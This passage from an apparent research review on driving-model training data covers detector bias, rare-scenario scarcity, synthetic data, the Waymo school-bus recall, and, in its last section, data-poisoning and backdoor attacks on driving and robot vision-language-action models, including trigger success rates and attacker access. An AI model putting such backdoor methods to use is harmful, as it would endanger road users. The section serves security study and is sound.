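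Detectors did worse on people with straight elbows, although these made up 75% of the pedestrians in the test images. They also did worse on people seen from the side, who were slightly more common in those images than people seen from behind. Scarcity is hard to accept as the explanation, though the detectors' training data may have had different shares. Side views matter for safety because they usually show someone crossing the road.

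Being partly hidden had a much larger effect, which varied with the body part hidden. ALFNet, a pedestrian detector, missed 34% of people overall at one common setting. Its miss rate was nearly 30 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden, but only about 5 points higher when an eye was. An eye is often hidden just because the person is facing away, while hidden ankles often mean that a parked car or another person is covering the legs.

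Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest gaps. Its miss rate rose by about 6 points when a pedestrian's left ankle was hidden. Its developers had trained it on large and varied datasets before specialising it on pedestrians. This suggests that variety helps, but the detectors also differ in design, which may explain some of the results.

### Mobility aids and the rarest objects

Most driving datasets label pedestrians without recording whether they use a wheelchair, walker or cane, according to *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a mobility-aid dataset. Auditors therefore can't check how well most driving datasets represent people who use mobility aids. Specialised datasets exist, but the one described in *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), which has more than 17,000 images, was recorded indoors, in places such as hospitals. A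 detector that does well on those images could still miss a wheelchair user between parked cars.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) counted rare objects directly. It combined 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets, and annotators searched them for 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, people with sticks or crutches, animals, fog and emergency workers. The work took eight months and averaged more than a minute per image, and each image was reviewed at least twice.

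The public part of the dataset has 344,966 images. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of them, or 0.07%, and some appear in fewer than 50. Some sources contain successive frames of the same scene, so the number of separate encounters with these classes is even smaller. Only one of the 11 source datasets contains all 90 classes.

Mostipak's *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from the data-tool company Voxel51, uses counts from the public labels to show that some rare classes are far rarer than others. Donkeys appear in nine images, and there are 32 boxes around firefighters and six around medical staff, compared with about 125,000 around traffic cones.

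Datasets assembled from unusual scenes can hide this scarcity. Embacher and colleagues compared their dataset with CODA, a collection of preselected difficult scenes, and found that rare classes were often only about a tenth as frequent in their own data. A developer who estimated real frequencies from CODA would greatly overestimate how common these classes are.

*SearchAD* also tests whether existing models can find these images. For a class with 100 relevant images, the score is the share of them that appear in the first 100 search results. The best method averaged 17.9%. Training a weaker method on *SearchAD*'s labels raised its score from 11.9% to 15.6%.

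Small objects were the hardest to find. On a 0-to-100 measure of how highly relevant images rank in the search results, one model scored 13.5 for the largest third of objects and 1.5 for the smallest third. Searches also confused related things, such as cows and road signs showing cows. A developer who relies on such a search will mostly collect large, nearby examples and leave out the distant ones that are also difficult for detectors.

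### Training in one city and driving in another

Places can be missing as well as people. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, trained planners on recordings from either Boston or Singapore and tested them in the other city. The cities differ in road layout and in the side of the road on which people drive. The table shows the average path error in metres for the planner SparseDrive, before and after further training on randomly chosen local data:

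| Transfer | No local data | 5% of local data | 15% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 0.904 | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.544 |
| Singapore to Boston | 1.014 | 0.767 | 0.711 | 0.671 |

Using all the local data cut the error by 40% in Singapore and 34% in Boston. Part of this could come from simply having more data, but most of it probably comes from the data being local, since doubling the ordinary data on the Li Auto curve reduces the error by only 12%.

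Training on 5% of the local data produced roughly 70% of the full improvement in Boston, but only about 4% in Singapore. The experiment doesn't explain this difference. MOSAIC's results also varied by city, so developers can't assume that a fixed number of local clips will be enough everywhere.

The result also depends on the model. Using all the local data reduced the path error of VAD, another end-to-end planner, by only 4% in each city. The experiment doesn't include models trained only on data from the test city, so it can't show how much worse a model trained elsewhere performs than a purely local one.

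A change in training method can partly make up for missing data. Yasarla and colleagues added a component that learns a set of typical scenes, each paired with a recorded path, and predicts a path from the scenes most like the current one. They trained the planner partly to agree with these predictions. When SparseDrive was trained without any data from Singapore, this method reduced its error there from 0.904 to 0.791 metres.

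The paper says that the method helps with rare cases because it gives more weight to uncertain predictions. However, its formula divides the path error by the variance, which gives uncertain predictions less weight. The method did improve results on this test, but the paper's explanation for the improvement is doubtful.

### Darkness, rain and blur

Darkness makes both adults and children much harder to detect. In the first version of the study by Li and colleagues, the four detectors designed for pedestrians missed about 29% of adults and 49% of children by day, and 63% of adults and 80% of children at night. These detectors' overall figures for children are the same in both versions of the study. The gap between adults and children was slightly smaller at night, but the night images included only about 70 children, too few to establish that the gap really changed.

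The effect of rain depended on the type of detector. In the revised version, the pedestrian detectors missed 28% of adults in dry weather and 50% in rain, while the four general object detectors missed 8% in both. Broader training data may have made the general detectors more robust, but the study didn't test that.

The paper suggests that rain may reduce bias, because the difference in miss rates between children and adults was no longer statistically significant for three of the pedestrian detectors. The loss of significance is probably due to a small sample. All the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 children, and the average gap stayed at 21 to 22 points. The datasets contained too little fog and snow to test either.

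The researchers also propose brightening images or raising their contrast to make detection fairer. Their figures give little reason to expect that higher contrast would make detection fairer for children, since the age gap was 18.1 points in the highest-contrast images and 18.3 points in the lowest-contrast ones.

To evaluate planners, Yasarla and colleagues altered test images to imitate low light and motion blur. They report that SparseDrive performed significantly worse in both conditions, but their numbers show a drop only with blur. The path error was 0.65 metres on normal images, 0.73 with blur and 0.58 in low light.

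SparseDrive also receives data on the car's own motion, so the low-light result may reflect the shortcut of planning from that motion. AD-MLP, the planner without cameras, had an error of 0.66 metres on the normal test, so a low error doesn't show that a planner can detect pedestrians in the dark.

Training on altered images clearly helped with blur, reducing the error to 0.57 metres and the collision rate from 0.37% to 0.12%. With low light, the error fell slightly but the collision rate rose from 0.15% to 0.23%. That is an increase from roughly 9 to 14 collisions in about 6,000 test samples, which could easily be chance.

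### What changes with generative driving models

The pedestrian audits tested detectors, which output a box for each person they find. A vision-language-action model or a video world model may not output boxes, so auditors can't calculate its miss rate the same way. They could instead change only the pedestrian in a scene, for example by replacing an adult with a child, and compare the planned paths or generated videos.

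Such a test would also cover a problem that detection audits miss, because a model can recognise everyone equally well and still imitate drivers who treat people differently. UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* reports on a study of drivers and pedestrians in which appearing to be homeless was a very significant variable, and raises the concern that AI trained on footage of such encounters could adopt the same behaviour. The study measured human drivers, so the effect on a trained model is a prediction. If it occurs, adding more recordings of homeless pedestrians would reinforce the behaviour unless developers also selected for good driving.

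### When rebalancing helps

Rebalancing means giving an under-represented group or condition a larger share of the training data. It should work best when the model lacks examples and the new examples contain what it needs to learn. The blur experiment, the transfer from Singapore to Boston, and the Li Auto experiment's extra clips of scenarios where the model was weak all fit this description.

Collecting more training pictures is less promising when something other than a shortage of them causes the errors. A distant child covers few pixels, and more pictures of children might teach a detector to use those pixels better, but a higher-resolution camera addresses the lack of detail directly. Similarly, more pictures of people behind parked cars could teach a detector to recognise a head and shoulders, but it still couldn't see someone who is completely hidden.

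Rebalancing by frequency alone can do harm, as it did with TransFuser++'s speed classes. In the posture audit, it would have given less weight to people with straight elbows, even though they were harder to detect.

To find out whether scarcity causes the gap for children, researchers would have to train the same detector twice, once with more examples of children and once with the same number of additional adults, then compare results for people who appear the same size in the image. Classes with only a few dozen images may have too little real data for this experiment, which is one reason developers generate synthetic examples.

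## Experiments that train on generated rare scenarios

When a fleet has recorded a rare scenario only a few times, developers can generate more examples. They may use a video world model, a simulator with hand-built graphics, or a 3D reconstruction of a recorded street rendered from new positions. In each case, they vary the scene, label the result, ideally discard bad clips, and mix the rest with real recordings. A video world model often needs an extra step first, because its training data included too few examples of the rare case for it to reproduce the case on request.

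### A truck hidden by trees

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used trucks hauling large trees to test their video world model, which generates matching footage for several cameras and a lidar. From behind, such a truck looks like a mass of branches, and the team had found fewer than five clips of one in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

They first adapted the model to the rare truck, using a training set split evenly between clips of the truck and clips of ordinary driving. They left the original network unchanged and trained only a small set of additional parameters for a few hundred steps. Retraining the whole network on so few clips could have reduced the variety of its output and weakened its control over position, weather and lighting.

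To generate a clip, a developer specifies the scene and describes the truck with a category, a reference picture and a short text. A 3D box sets the truck's position in each frame and can also serve as the label, so nobody has to annotate the clip by hand. The developer can change these inputs to put the same kind of truck into many scenes.

That label is correct only if the generative model draws the right object inside the box. Cheng and colleagues checked this for road users in general by running a vision-language model on image crops. It recognised the requested type of object in 90.6% of generated crops and 95.4% of crops from real footage. It matched the object to its reference picture in 62.7% of generated crops and 87.0% of real ones. The generative model therefore usually draws the right kind of object but often gets the details wrong.

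The researchers generated 500 ten-second clips of the truck, added them to 50,000 real clips and trained an object detector on the mixture. They don't describe any filtering of the 500 clips.

| Training data | Detection rate for tree-hauling trucks | Average precision on ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real and 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The test set had 99 labelled boxes around tree-hauling trucks. Adding the generated clips to the training data raised the number the detector found from one to 69. Accuracy on ordinary data didn't fall, probably because the generated clips made up only 1% of the training data.

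The paper doesn't report where the 99 boxes came from. At ten frames per second, a single truck in view for ten seconds could account for all of them. Since so few real clips exist, the test may include the same trucks that the world model learned from, and the result would then be weak evidence that the detector can find a truck with a different load. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a detector trained repeatedly on the few real clips, so it can't show how much the generated variety added. Detecting the truck is also only one part of driving safely behind it.

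### Who supplies the right manoeuvre

An object detector needs only boxes as labels, but a driving model needs a path to imitate, and no human has driven through a generated scene to provide one.

In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) rebuilt recorded streets with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. They moved the car off its recorded path, for example towards the edge of the lane, and had a rule-based planner work out how to continue. For comparison, they also tried recorded human paths that led back towards the original route. The planner's paths were less human but more varied, and driving models usually learned more from them. However, like PDM-Lite, the planner is given the exact position of every vehicle, so it may react to things that the cameras don't show.

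*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used human drivers instead. Its vision-language-action model first drives in a simulator. When the model crashes or gets stuck, the simulator replays the scenario with a person in a virtual-reality headset, who takes over if the situation becomes dangerous. The system records the images, the model's action and the person's correction.

Training then compares the two actions in each pair. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) be the model's score for action *y* in situation *x*, with *y*⁺ the person's action and *y*⁻ the model's. The method treats *σ*(*β*·[*g*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *g*(*x*, *y*⁻)]) as the probability that the person's action is better, where *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 and *β* controls how strongly the difference in scores affects the probability. Training raises this probability, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do.

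In one scenario, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a broken-down vehicle. The original model kept its speed and braked too late. After training on the person's response, it changed lanes in time.

On Dev10, a subset of the closed-loop CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive, the driving score rose from 53.3 to 72.2 and the share of routes completed successfully rose from 20% to 50%. If Dev10 contains ten routes, as its name suggests, the model succeeded on five instead of two, a difference that could be chance. The paper also claims a lead of 15 percentage points over the best earlier method, but that method's result doesn't come from Dev10, so the two results aren't comparable.

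*SAFER* (2026) also trains on failures in CARLA, but these failures come from partly trained driving programs and scripted disturbances. An expert program labels every situation that follows. The complete system raised the driving score on 76 routes from 0.65 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Adding data aimed at its remaining problems with pedestrians raised the score to 0.80.

### How much generated data to add

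Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained the planner VAD on about 32,000 real samples and then fine-tuned it with 6,000 generated ones, or 16% of the total. In closed-loop tests on reconstructed streets that were new to the planner, average route completion rose from 42% to 53%, and the rate of collisions with vehicles fell by more than half. Route completion for a second planner, GenAD, rose from 45% to 50%. The simulator had no pedestrians or cyclists, so the results cover only conflicts with other vehicles.

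Tian and colleagues varied the share of generated scenes more widely, adding as many as 237,000 to a fixed set of real data. They tested their planners on a difficult two-stage part of NAVSIM. The first stage uses 244 real scenes, and the second uses 4,164 rendered scenes that place the car in other positions. The planner never drives continuously, so the test only approximates a closed-loop one.

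The best share of generated data depended on the type of planner. A version of TransFuser that predicts a single path stopped improving, and then got worse, once there was as much generated data as real data. DiffusionDrive, which samples its path from a learned distribution, kept improving. The researchers attribute the difference to each real scene producing several generated versions with different correct paths, which a single-path model tends to average. Generative driving models may therefore be able to use more generated data.

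Choosing the right scenes can matter more than adding as many as possible. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, took the scenes from *SimScale* and selected those that resembled the planner's failures. They repeated the selection over several rounds of training and testing. The table shows DiffusionDrive's scores out of 100 on the difficult test and on a broader NAVSIM test with 12,146 real scenes:

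| Generated scenes added to 85,000 real ones | Generated share | Difficult test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27.5 | 84.2 |
| 50,000 at random | 37% | 29.5 | – |
| 50,000 selected | 37% | 32.4 | 85.6 |
| 100,000 selected | 54% | 33.5 | 85.9 |
| 237,000 without selection | 74% | 32.6 | 85.9 |

On the difficult test, 50,000 selected scenes were almost as useful as 237,000 unselected ones. Selection also reduced the data needed on the broad test, but didn't raise the best score.

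In NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), a driving model reached the same open-loop error with 60,000 real clips, with 50,000 real and 25,000 generated clips, or with 39,000 real and 117,000 generated clips. By this estimate, the first 25,000 generated clips replaced 10,000 real ones, or 2.5 generated clips for each real one. The next 92,000 replaced only 11,000, or more than 8 for each real one. These figures are for driving in general. In a separate test on targeted scenarios, generated clips improved accuracy significantly although they made up no more than 2% of the training data.

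### Gains on generated test scenes

Most of these closed-loop results come from simulated or reconstructed scenes. The two stages of the difficult NAVSIM test allow a direct comparison, because Tian and colleagues report the gain from generated training data separately for real and rendered scenes:

| Planner | Gain on real scenes | Gain on rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser version | 5.0 | 5.6 |
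| DiffusionDrive | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller network | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger network | 2.1 | 6.9 |

All four planners gained more on the rendered scenes. For DiffusionDrive, almost the whole improvement was there.

There are two plausible reasons for the gain. The training scenes and the rendered test scenes both come from Gaussian splatting, so the planners could have become used to the look of the images. The rendered test scenes also put the car in unusual positions, which the generated data teaches planners to handle. In the second case the gain could carry over to real roads, but the experiment can't separate the two. Testing the same planners on scenes from a different type of renderer, or on real recordings of a car recovering from a poor position, would help.

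Ge and colleagues found a similar difference. They measured their large closed-loop gains in the simulator that had produced the training data. On real recordings, adding 2,000 generated samples to 28,000 real ones reduced VAD's average path error only from 1.09 to 1.04 metres. They point out that these recordings are mostly of ordinary driving, which leaves little room for improvement. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also reports fewer collisions after training in scenes from a world model, but it measures collisions in such scenes too.

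Better performance on generated test scenes shows that the driving model has learned to handle the scenario as the generator depicts it. If the same generator produced the training and test scenes, the generator's mistakes can raise the score. For example, the generator might always leave a tree-hauling truck's brake lights visible, although branches cover them on real trucks. A driving model could learn to rely on the lights and pass every generated test, but still brake too late on the road.

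### Collisions that the generator leaves out

A generator can pass on errors from its own training data, including any that an attacker has planted. One such error arises because recorded driving almost always ends safely.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested world models on 100 dashcam videos that ended in a collision. Each model received the path of the car with the dashcam and an image from shortly before the impact, and had to generate what happened next. Two published models, Vista and GEM, often generated futures without a collision, like the safe endings in their training data.

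The researchers then trained their own model on roughly equal amounts of ordinary driving and accident footage, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. It predicted the collisions more reliably than the published models and generated relatively few false collisions in clips of normal driving. A car that used the model to choose its path could brake needlessly in response to a false collision.

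The comparison favours the new model because its training videos came from the same collection as the test videos. The model could have learned to associate that kind of footage with crashes, but the low rate of false collisions suggests that this isn't the main explanation. The study measures the generator's error but doesn't train a driving model on the faulty clips, so it can't show how much of the error such a model would learn.

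Simulated bad driving can supply some of the outcomes missing from real driving data. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) added 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator to more than 4 million real ones. Some of the CARLA clips showed a car with randomly chosen steering and speed. With the CARLA clips in training, the generated video followed a requested path more closely, and the error fell from 1.18 to 0.86 on a measure where real footage scores 0.58. That test used ordinary human paths. For dangerous paths, the evidence is human raters' preference for *ReSim*'s videos over those of other models.

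### Other road users who don't react

A generated scene can look realistic even if the people in it don't behave as real people would. If the driving model's car moves to a new position but the other cars repeat their recorded movements, they may drive into it or leave gaps that real drivers would close.

Tian and colleagues compared training on scenes in which other vehicles reacted with training on scenes in which they didn't. The larger version of GTRS-Dense scored 46.7 with 120,000 reactive scenes and 45.6 with 141,000 non-reactive ones. The smaller version scored 44.4 with reactive scenes and 43.7 with non-reactive ones. The reactive scenes produced modestly higher scores even though there were fewer of them. The reactive vehicles follow a standard formula for keeping a safe distance, which can't describe a cyclist losing control or a driver going the wrong way.

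*ReactDrive* (2026) makes a similar comparison between two video world models. The researchers trained the same planner on equal numbers of scenes from each, using the same source scenes and path labels. The planner scored 98.4 for avoiding collisions when trained on clips from *ReactDrive*, which models how others respond to the car, and 97.8 when trained on clips from NVIDIA's Cosmos3. Better reactions may not be the only cause of the higher score, since the two generators also differ in other ways.

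### Filtering generated clips

Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang (2025) measured the damage that bad clips do in *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* They generated driving videos with Veo 3, Sora and Pika, which are general-purpose systems, and sorted the errors they found. Some were in appearance and physics, such as a bicycle that vanished between frames or a car that seemed to melt. Others were in behaviour and road layout, such as cars sliding sideways or contradictory lane markings.

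Their filter scores each clip from 0 to 1 by combining object detection, tracking, a check on whether vehicles keep to their lanes, and a vision-language model's answers to questions about the clip. With a threshold of 0.2, it keeps about half the clips.

The researchers trained a detector on KITTI alone, with unfiltered clips added, and with the same number of frames from filtered clips. They tested all three versions on real KITTI images:

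| Training data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| KITTI only | 42.0 |
| KITTI and unfiltered clips | 39.4 |
| KITTI and filtered clips | 44.5 |

Adding unfiltered clips therefore made the detector worse than using no generated data, while adding filtered clips improved it. People drew the boxes in the generated videos, so automatic labelling errors don't explain the damage. The detector processes one image at a time, so implausible motion can't have affected it directly. The likely cause is how the objects looked. A driving model that processes video could also learn from the motion errors, but this test doesn't measure that effect.

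The filter's scores correlate only weakly with people's quality ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A stricter threshold of 0.3 left cleaner but fewer clips, which slightly reduced the benefit for detectors.

A more serious weakness of the filter is that it may reject useful clips of rare scenarios. It lowers the score of clips in which vehicles cross solid lines or drive the wrong way, and the researchers also count pedestrians walking in the middle of the road as a behaviour error. These are probably generator mistakes in a clip of ordinary traffic, but a developer may have requested such a scene, and a car passing roadworks may have to cross a solid line. Xiang and colleagues tested detection of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in general, so their results don't show how many useful rare clips the filter removed. A filter for rare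 scenarios would have to compare each clip with what the developer requested rather than with normal traffic.

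## What vehicles on public roads have shown

Outsiders studying vehicles on public roads see only the behaviour and have to infer its cause, usually without access to the training data, whereas researchers running a training experiment know what data went into the model. Two federal agencies and a school district have published documents on Waymo's robotaxis passing stopped school buses, so that case shows how much outsiders can infer about a cause.

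In Texas, drivers who approach a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm must stop and stay stopped. The arm carries an ordinary stop sign, but drivers who stop at the much more common signs on posts may then drive on.

### From the first passes to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that was letting students off. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm. The agency, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an evaluation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

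Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could identify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

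Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October while investigating a rise in passes. On 30 October the company decided on an urgent fix, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises keeping out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 20 November, lists 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the passes happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Some of the cars may not have received the updates yet, so these five passes don't prove that the fix failed.

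The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-run hours, and Waymo declined. On 24 November, NHTSA asked whether the company would pause operations and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Every car already had the update, so the recall put the defect on record without changing how the cars drove. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

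### Four hours in a parking lot

In early December, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered to let Waymo use school buses and a parking lot. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo then brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. For four hours, district staff did whatever Waymo's team asked. Hafezizadeh said Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations afterwards.

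Hafezizadeh described the session as a test of the software. In a statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Waymo called it a joint data collection and mentioned "various light patterns". Neither account makes clear whether Waymo used the recordings to train a model, test one or adjust the rules for recognising lights. If the company did train on them, it would still have had to label the clips, retrain the model, validate the result and deploy it to the fleet. Even the urgent fix, a change to software that the engineers had already written, took 18 days from decision to full deployment. The later violations may therefore have involved cars whose software did not yet reflect anything recorded in the session.

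The violations are also too few to show a trend. The district had recorded 19 by 20 November and 24 by mid-January. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, that is five more in roughly five school weeks. The earlier rate would have produced seven or eight, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the 24 violations happened on 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 on a clear morning. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and issues recommendations but doesn't regulate, reconstructed it from video. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

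1. A school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, before any other vehicle did.
3. Three human-driven cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another human-driven car passed the bus.
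6. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

The Waymo car's first response was correct, but a human assistant then gave it false information. More training clips might have raised the software's confidence enough for it to act without human help, but they couldn't have corrected the assistant's answer. The investigators have not yet named a probable cause. They are also examining other passes in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

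### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

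NHTSA doesn't give the number of incidents, but a minimum can be estimated from the Austin letter. At least 14 of the district's 19 passes happened before the update was complete. If NHTSA's total includes those 14, at least 15 more must have happened after the update to make up a majority. Austin added only five to its count between its letter and mid-January, so the rest must have happened later, in other places or without the district's knowledge.

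Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The lack of citations is meaningful in Austin because all 519 of the district's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. At the rate of autumn 2025, the cameras would have recorded about 30 more passes in the roughly 20 school weeks since March. It is weaker evidence for cities without such cameras, where a citation depends on a witness. It also doesn't show what helped, since Waymo could have changed the software, the instructions to remote assistants, the training data or several of these.

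Whether Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses more or less often than human drivers depends on how often they meet one, which probably only the company knows. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, so Waymo's 24 in about half a school year were around 0.7% of the total for that period. If its cars made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they passed illegally less often than average. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that their record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. By the same arithmetic, that would put Waymo's share of these encounters at about 0.07%. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus.

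### More than one cause

The recall report explains some of the passes, but probably not all. It links 12 citations to the August release, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 passes unaccounted for. Some of the remaining passes may have had the same cause but not led to a citation by the report's cut-off date.

Atlanta's public schools also recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal. In the September case, Waymo said that its car couldn't see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* (O'Kane, 2025). If so, they were hidden from the car's viewpoint, and more training clips would not have made them visible. More clips could still teach a model that a bus standing at the kerb with its door open may be unloading children.

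Training data could have contributed even to the defect that Waymo described. Developers often train the software that predicts other road users' behavior on recorded traffic, and in most recordings the driver of a bus behind or beside a car is trying to pass. Software trained on few examples of buses loading children might predict that those buses will also try to pass. But the recall report doesn't say whether the August change involved new data, a new network or new hand-written code. Waymo describes the remedy as changing which of two goals takes priority.

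Hafezizadeh observed that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. A model might do this if it had learned about stop signs from thousands of examples and about school buses from only a handful. But a car that stops, then drives on because its software classifies it as blocking the bus, would look the same from outside. Koopman regards rare situations with their own rules as a typical difficulty for end-to-end learning, but explicitly leaves open whether this caused the cars to pass the buses.

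### What the session could have taught

If Waymo did train on the recordings from the parking lot, the seven buses from different manufacturers would give a model useful variety in the position, colour and flashing of the lights. That could reduce the uncertainty that led the car to request assistance on 12 January. It would do little for a car that recognises the signals and still decides to move out of the way.

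Staged clips can also differ from real traffic in ways that matter for the decision to stay stopped. On 12 January, the bus was on the other side of a five-lane street, and four cars drove past it while the Waymo car waited. In Atlanta, the car approached from the side. It is unclear from the two published accounts of the session whether the participants staged scenes like these, so the case is compatible with a mismatch between staged clips and real traffic but isn't evidence of one.

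The public record contains no before-and-after comparison like the one in the Li Auto experiment. A comparable test for Waymo would compare how often two versions of the software, differing only in the school-bus clips used to train them, stay stopped in the same encounters.

Recordings of ordinary traffic can also contain the wrong manoeuvre. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. Austin has 7,000 such passes a year, so a dataset of everyday traffic around school buses would probably include many of them unless someone removed them. Training a model to imitate more of this unfiltered traffic could teach it the wrong manoeuvre more firmly.

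The remote assistant's "No" could do similar damage if a developer reused it in training without checking it, because it would attach a false label to a rare clip. Answers like this one provide labels, with little extra work, for the scenes that the software handles poorly. The NTSB doesn't say in its account whether Waymo reuses such answers.

### Who notices the failure

A developer can add a failure to its training data only after someone has noticed it. Waymo's own monitoring found what the company calls the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. A media report prompted the federal investigation, and the school district's cameras supplied most of the known cases. Koopman points out that the reports come mainly from Austin because its buses have cameras. A dataset of failures built from such reports would overrepresent Austin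 streets relative to those in cities where nobody was filming.

Waymo's total mileage did little to reveal the problem. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but that was before the August release. The 12 citations in the recall report cover about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove some 14 million miles. That is roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles, too rare to show up in an average over all driving. A test made up only of the kind of encounter that led to the citations, repeated for every release, would have been much more likely to catch the problem.

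### Whether recall records would reveal poisoning

Waymo traced the defect to its own software change, and nothing in the recall report or the federal agencies' accounts suggests that anyone tampered with its data. Such records are a weak test for data poisoning, though. The recall form has fields for part numbers and suppliers, but none for training data. In its information request to Waymo, NHTSA defined the system under investigation broadly enough to include data and asked for every relevant change since March 2020, but it did not ask for the training data by name in any of its 12 numbered requests.

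If an attacker had poisoned a model so that it drove past stopped buses, the first public signs would probably look much like those in Austin. There would be scattered violations, then the company would find the faulty behaviour and release an update to suppress it. The company could do this by adding a rule, without ever examining the clips that caused the behaviour. The training data may therefore have been poisoned even if a recall report doesn't mention it. To rule out poisoning, investigators would need the training set, a record of where each clip came from, and a way to retrain the model without the suspicious clips.

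## Experiments that poison the training data

Researchers who poison a dataset know which examples they changed, and they can train the same model with and without those examples. Unlike recall records, their experiments can therefore show that false data caused a failure. The experiments can't show how often anyone attacks real driving data, because the researchers attacked only their own copies of the models.

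### Goals and access

The crudest goal of poisoning is to make a model worse at everything. *State Backdoor* (2026), a study of vision-language-action models that control robots, reports that poisoning with random movements severely damaged the model's normal behaviour. Ordinary tests reveal such damage, so a developer would probably discard the model before release.

An attacker can instead try to make the model fail on one kind of scene, such as traffic cones at night. If the scene is rare, this takes few false examples. The attacker doesn't have to be there when the model fails, because any car that uses the model is at risk when it encounters such a scene.

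To use a backdoor, an attacker usually has to change the training data and later produce the trigger on the road. The attacker can then choose when the model fails, and ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The backdoors worked in at least 96.7% of trigger tests. Accuracy on unaltered images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points, even when 20% of the training examples were false.

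*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) classifies attacks by whether they target the data, the model or the input. Poisoning targets the data or the model. Using a patch on the road to mislead a trained model is an attack on the input and requires no access to training.

Experiments differ in how much access they give the attacker. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, assume the attacker works for an outside annotation company. Developers often use such companies, and the creators of nuScenes, a widely used public driving dataset, credit one with labelling it. But this attacker can also add recordings and change the recorded actions, which an annotator who only draws boxes couldn't do. In BadDreamer, the attack by Shuai and colleagues, the attacker can add video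 clips to the fine-tuning data but can't change any recorded path or the car's software.

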